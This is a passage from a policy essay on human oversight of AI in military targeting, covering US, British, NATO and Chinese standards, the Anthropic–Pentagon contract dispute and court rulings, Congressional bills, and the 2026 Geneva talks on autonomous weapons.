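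The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles are broader, covering all of its AI, including decision-support systems. They call for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A Maven reviewer therefore has a standard to meet, but "appropriate" is again undefined.

Britain's main document is Joint Service Publication 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It covers AI throughout British defence and puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022. One principle requires that the relevant people understand a system's outputs and that designers give them the means to do so. This requirement is more useful to a reviewer than a call for appropriate judgment, because an officer who cannot find out why the software flagged a building can point to a specific failure. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate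 human involvement", which can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance.

NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, also apply to AI in general. They repeat the American phrase about judgment and care. They add that applications should be understandable and traceable, and that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Traceability would help an investigator. The ability to switch off Maven would have been of little use at Minab, because nobody involved appears to have noticed anything wrong with it before the strike.

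China has said it supports a ban on a narrow class of weapons. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five characteristics of these weapons, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to it would restrict armies very little. In 2022 China distinguished these "unacceptable" weapons from acceptable ones that people can suspend at any time. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among the states calling for new law, but "on use only", meaning that China would still allow states to develop the weapons. These positions do not cover advisory software.

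Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British advocacy group Article 36 popularised from 2013. It requires human involvement that can affect the outcome, rather than mere formal approval, but its supporters disagree about how much involvement is enough. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 in 2016, called for predictable technology, accurate information for the user, time to intervene, and someone to hold accountable. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that the system must respond to the morally relevant facts, such as the presence of civilians, and that at least one person involved must understand both the system and their own responsibility for its effects.

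American officials object to the word "control" in "meaningful human control". A pilot can have full control of a bomb and still drop it on the wrong house, and a crew that fires a homing missile gives up control but may still hit what it intended. The objection is even stronger for decision-support systems. The officer who said he approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds each had complete control, since nothing happened until he acted, but he did not exercise judgment about each man. Only the word "meaningful" would require more of someone in his position.

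His account is a useful test of the standards, although none of them bound him. He checked that the target was male and approved the name.

| Standard | Does it cover advisory software? | Would his approval breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Doubtful, unless the software is part of a weapon system | Probably not, since a person selected the target |
| Pentagon AI principles | Yes | Arguably, if appropriate care includes reading the evidence |
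| JSP 936 | Yes | Probably, if he did not understand why the software flagged the man |
| NATO principles | Yes | Arguably, on the same ground as the Pentagon's |
| China's position | No | No |
| Meaningful human control | Depends on the version | Yes, on most versions |

These answers are interpretations of the texts, and a government lawyer could dispute several of them. Because the policies are internal rules or political commitments, a victim's family generally cannot sue an army for failing to exercise "appropriate" care under one of them, though it may be able to rely on the law of war.

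### Hegseth's assurance

In spring 2026 Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", Lyngaas reported for CNN. No public evidence contradicts him if a lethal decision means the final approval of a strike. But the officials who described the inquiry said that the targeting of the school in Minab also went through the usual human reviews. Hegseth's statement does not cover how much the reviewers knew when they approved the target, or how far they relied on Maven.

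Pentagon policy also does not require the practice Hegseth described. The 2023 directive lets a weapon select its own targets if people have exercised appropriate judgment beforehand, although a Pentagon official told CNN that, according to the directive, the use of autonomous capabilities has always involved a person in the loop. A future defence secretary could therefore end the practice without breaking the directive.

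The law of war doesn't explicitly limit where armed forces may use AI in the steps leading to an attack, Lyngaas reported. Commanders may choose their tools but are responsible for the result. Legal experts told him that the speed of these tools raises new questions about when, and how often, a human must be involved. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. That test limits the use of AI, since relying on a ten-year-old database entry may well be unreasonable, but investigators apply it case by case, usually after people have died.

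American doctrine already anticipates a smaller human role. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's report. A chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. These passages are forecasts and do not authorise anyone to use such systems. The document also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but supplies none. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The latest publicly available edition dates from 2018, so the public cannot easily check the context of the reported passages.

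On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still awaiting the new version in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

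The memorandum says the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This could be a weaker requirement than human judgment, because an officer with the authority to approve a strike respects the chain of command even when approving it without opening the file. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the memorandum acknowledges a need for oversight of autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could keep the existing wording and add to it.

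### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

For a time, one of the few explicit American limits on military AI was in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. The contract was worth $200 million, and Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

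In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose product might threaten the security of its systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

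The government has a serious argument for the "any lawful use" term. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and nobody elected Anthropic to add further rules. Commanders also need software they can rely on. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted a version of this concern, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform functions the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's report *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the passage.

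The argument's weakness is that "lawful" excludes so little. American policy permits autonomous weapons, and the law does not specify how much of targeting AI may do. A company that accepts the term mostly accepts the Pentagon's own legal advice on how the company's product may be used. The Pentagon could also have ended the contract and bought another model if it found Anthropic's terms unworkable. The designation went further by restricting what other contractors could use.

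Anthropic has challenged two government designations made under different statutes, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under a procurement law that defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge held that a company openly enforcing limits on the use of its product did not fit that definition. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It was made under a 2018 law that refers to "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges said they did not disagree with the California ruling, because the statutes are different.

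Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and argued that the reasons were invented afterwards. They also feared that developers would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could bring a designation. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because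 it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion still stands, though it applies to Pentagon work and not to the whole federal government.

The dispute concerned only part of the question of whether people or machines will decide whom to kill, though public discussion often treats it as covering the whole question. Anthropic refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, but its published objection did not cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve. The war on Iran began the day after Trump and Hegseth's announcement, and American forces reportedly used Claude in it. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both prohibitions, an officer could still have approved a list that Claude had helped to rank without reading the files behind it. Training a restriction into the model would not easily solve this either, because the model has no information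 about how carefully the officer will read its output.

Other suppliers may be reluctant to ask for similar terms. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that NSPM-11 orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how it uses their products.

### What Congress has proposed

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

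A 2026 bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished the bill, its draft of the defence act for the 2027 fiscal year, on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Much of the relevant language comes from a separate bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, give those operators adequate data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a broader ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in her own bill.

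The committee's draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. For testing, it relies on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The draft is still far from becoming law, since the full Senate and the House must agree on one text before the president can sign it.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what the human judgment would look like. The bill's record-keeping provisions may therefore matter more than that phrase. If the military had to keep the data and logic behind each target, it could not easily tell a reporter that it had no way of knowing whether AI was involved, as Central Command did about the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The bill would also create a store of data on system failures and near misses. If the Pentagon counted wrong targets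 caught by reviewers as near misses, Congress would get its first regular evidence of what reviewers catch. However, the Pentagon could also read "near misses" to cover only weapons that malfunction.

ARI wants Congress to set a minimum amount of human involvement. It proposes a five-second decision window for autonomous engagements, which would be almost useless as a standard for approving target files because the 20-second checks reported in Gaza would easily meet it. Its second proposal is more useful. It would require a supplier to document its system's training data, known failures and appropriate uses before winning a contract. If Central Command staff had read such a document, they might have learned that Maven did not check for outdated intelligence. ARI argues that such conditions are much easier to impose before forces depend on a system.

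### The Geneva conference

International talks have focused on autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

Human Rights Watch holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference. The United States proposed a code of conduct instead, which got little support. The conference settled for ten days of talks in 2022 on "possible measures". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that by 2026 a group of government experts had agreed on elements of an instrument, but not on whether it would be binding.

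The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The News' *'Killer robots'* reports that Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and that delegates spent much of the last night arguing over a few words. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate".

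The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. Over the next two years, the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that, in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate, Anews reported.

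The mandate is a modest advance on 2021, because governments now have to produce a text. But the votes in New York do not bind anyone, and the consensus rule will still apply when the two years end, so the states that refused the word "negotiate" can also refuse the word "binding". Supporters could write a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the main producers probably would not join.

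### A new treaty or the existing law

Participants in the Geneva talks already accepted that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Governments that oppose a treaty argue that existing law is enough, because an attack that fails to distinguish civilians from fighters is illegal whatever weapon is used. They can also point out that there is still no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and that a hasty one might outlaw useful defences such as the Patriot missile system's automatic mode.

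Verification is probably the more difficult problem. Depending on its software, the same drone may attack a target that its pilot has marked or search for one itself, and the software can be changed after an inspection. Attacks in which nobody chose the target are also harder to count than missiles. A treaty might therefore restrain governments that keep their promises while others cheat.

Supporters of specific rules argue that general duties are too easy to satisfy on paper. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Engineers could design weapons to comply with such a rule, and prosecutors could use it in court. Under existing law, a prosecutor usually has to establish what a commander knew about the risk to civilians. If states made it a crime to use a prohibited weapon, an honest mistake about the target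 would not be a defence. The UN human rights office also warns that, without a ban, weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations. Those groups would not obey a treaty, but they might find the weapons harder to buy if fewer companies made them.

The history of the mine treaty gives each side some support. Its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably sooner, since Russia and Ukraine are already building AI into the drones they use against each other.

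The case for relying on existing law is stronger on what is forbidden than on enforcement. A court can apply Corn's question about reasonable reliance only if a case reaches it with the records intact, which seldom happens. A treaty that defined a few prohibited weapons and required states to record the limits set before each launch would improve on this, even without inspections. A voluntary text from the expert group that introduced another undefined term would help much less.

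### Would a ban change AI-assisted approval?

A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not affect most of the practices in this debate. Lavender produced names for officers to approve, and the Minab site went through human reviews after Maven recommended it. Neither system attacks anything by itself, so both would remain lawful under a ban, even if a person took only a few seconds to approve a target.

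A ban could even encourage such approvals. An army that wanted the speed of an autonomous weapon could add a screen with an "approve" button, assign a soldier to press it, and call the result a decision-support system. The drafters could prevent this only by defining what counts as human involvement. Human Rights Watch's definition partly does this, because it covers weapons that select and engage targets without *meaningful* human control. Under that wording, a system whose operator approves everything without reading it might count as an autonomous weapon. But a definition that depends on the operator's behaviour would be hard to apply, because the legality of the same system could change with its crew.

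CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* instead proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. In the United States, this could bring Maven under Directive 3000.09 and its testing requirements. It is hard to decide which software to include, since a map or a database of buildings also helps people choose targets. A workable rule might cover software that nominates or ranks particular people and objects for attack, and exclude software that only stores or displays information. That rule would exclude the database that held the faulty record behind the Minab strike, so it would need a separate duty to keep such records up to date.
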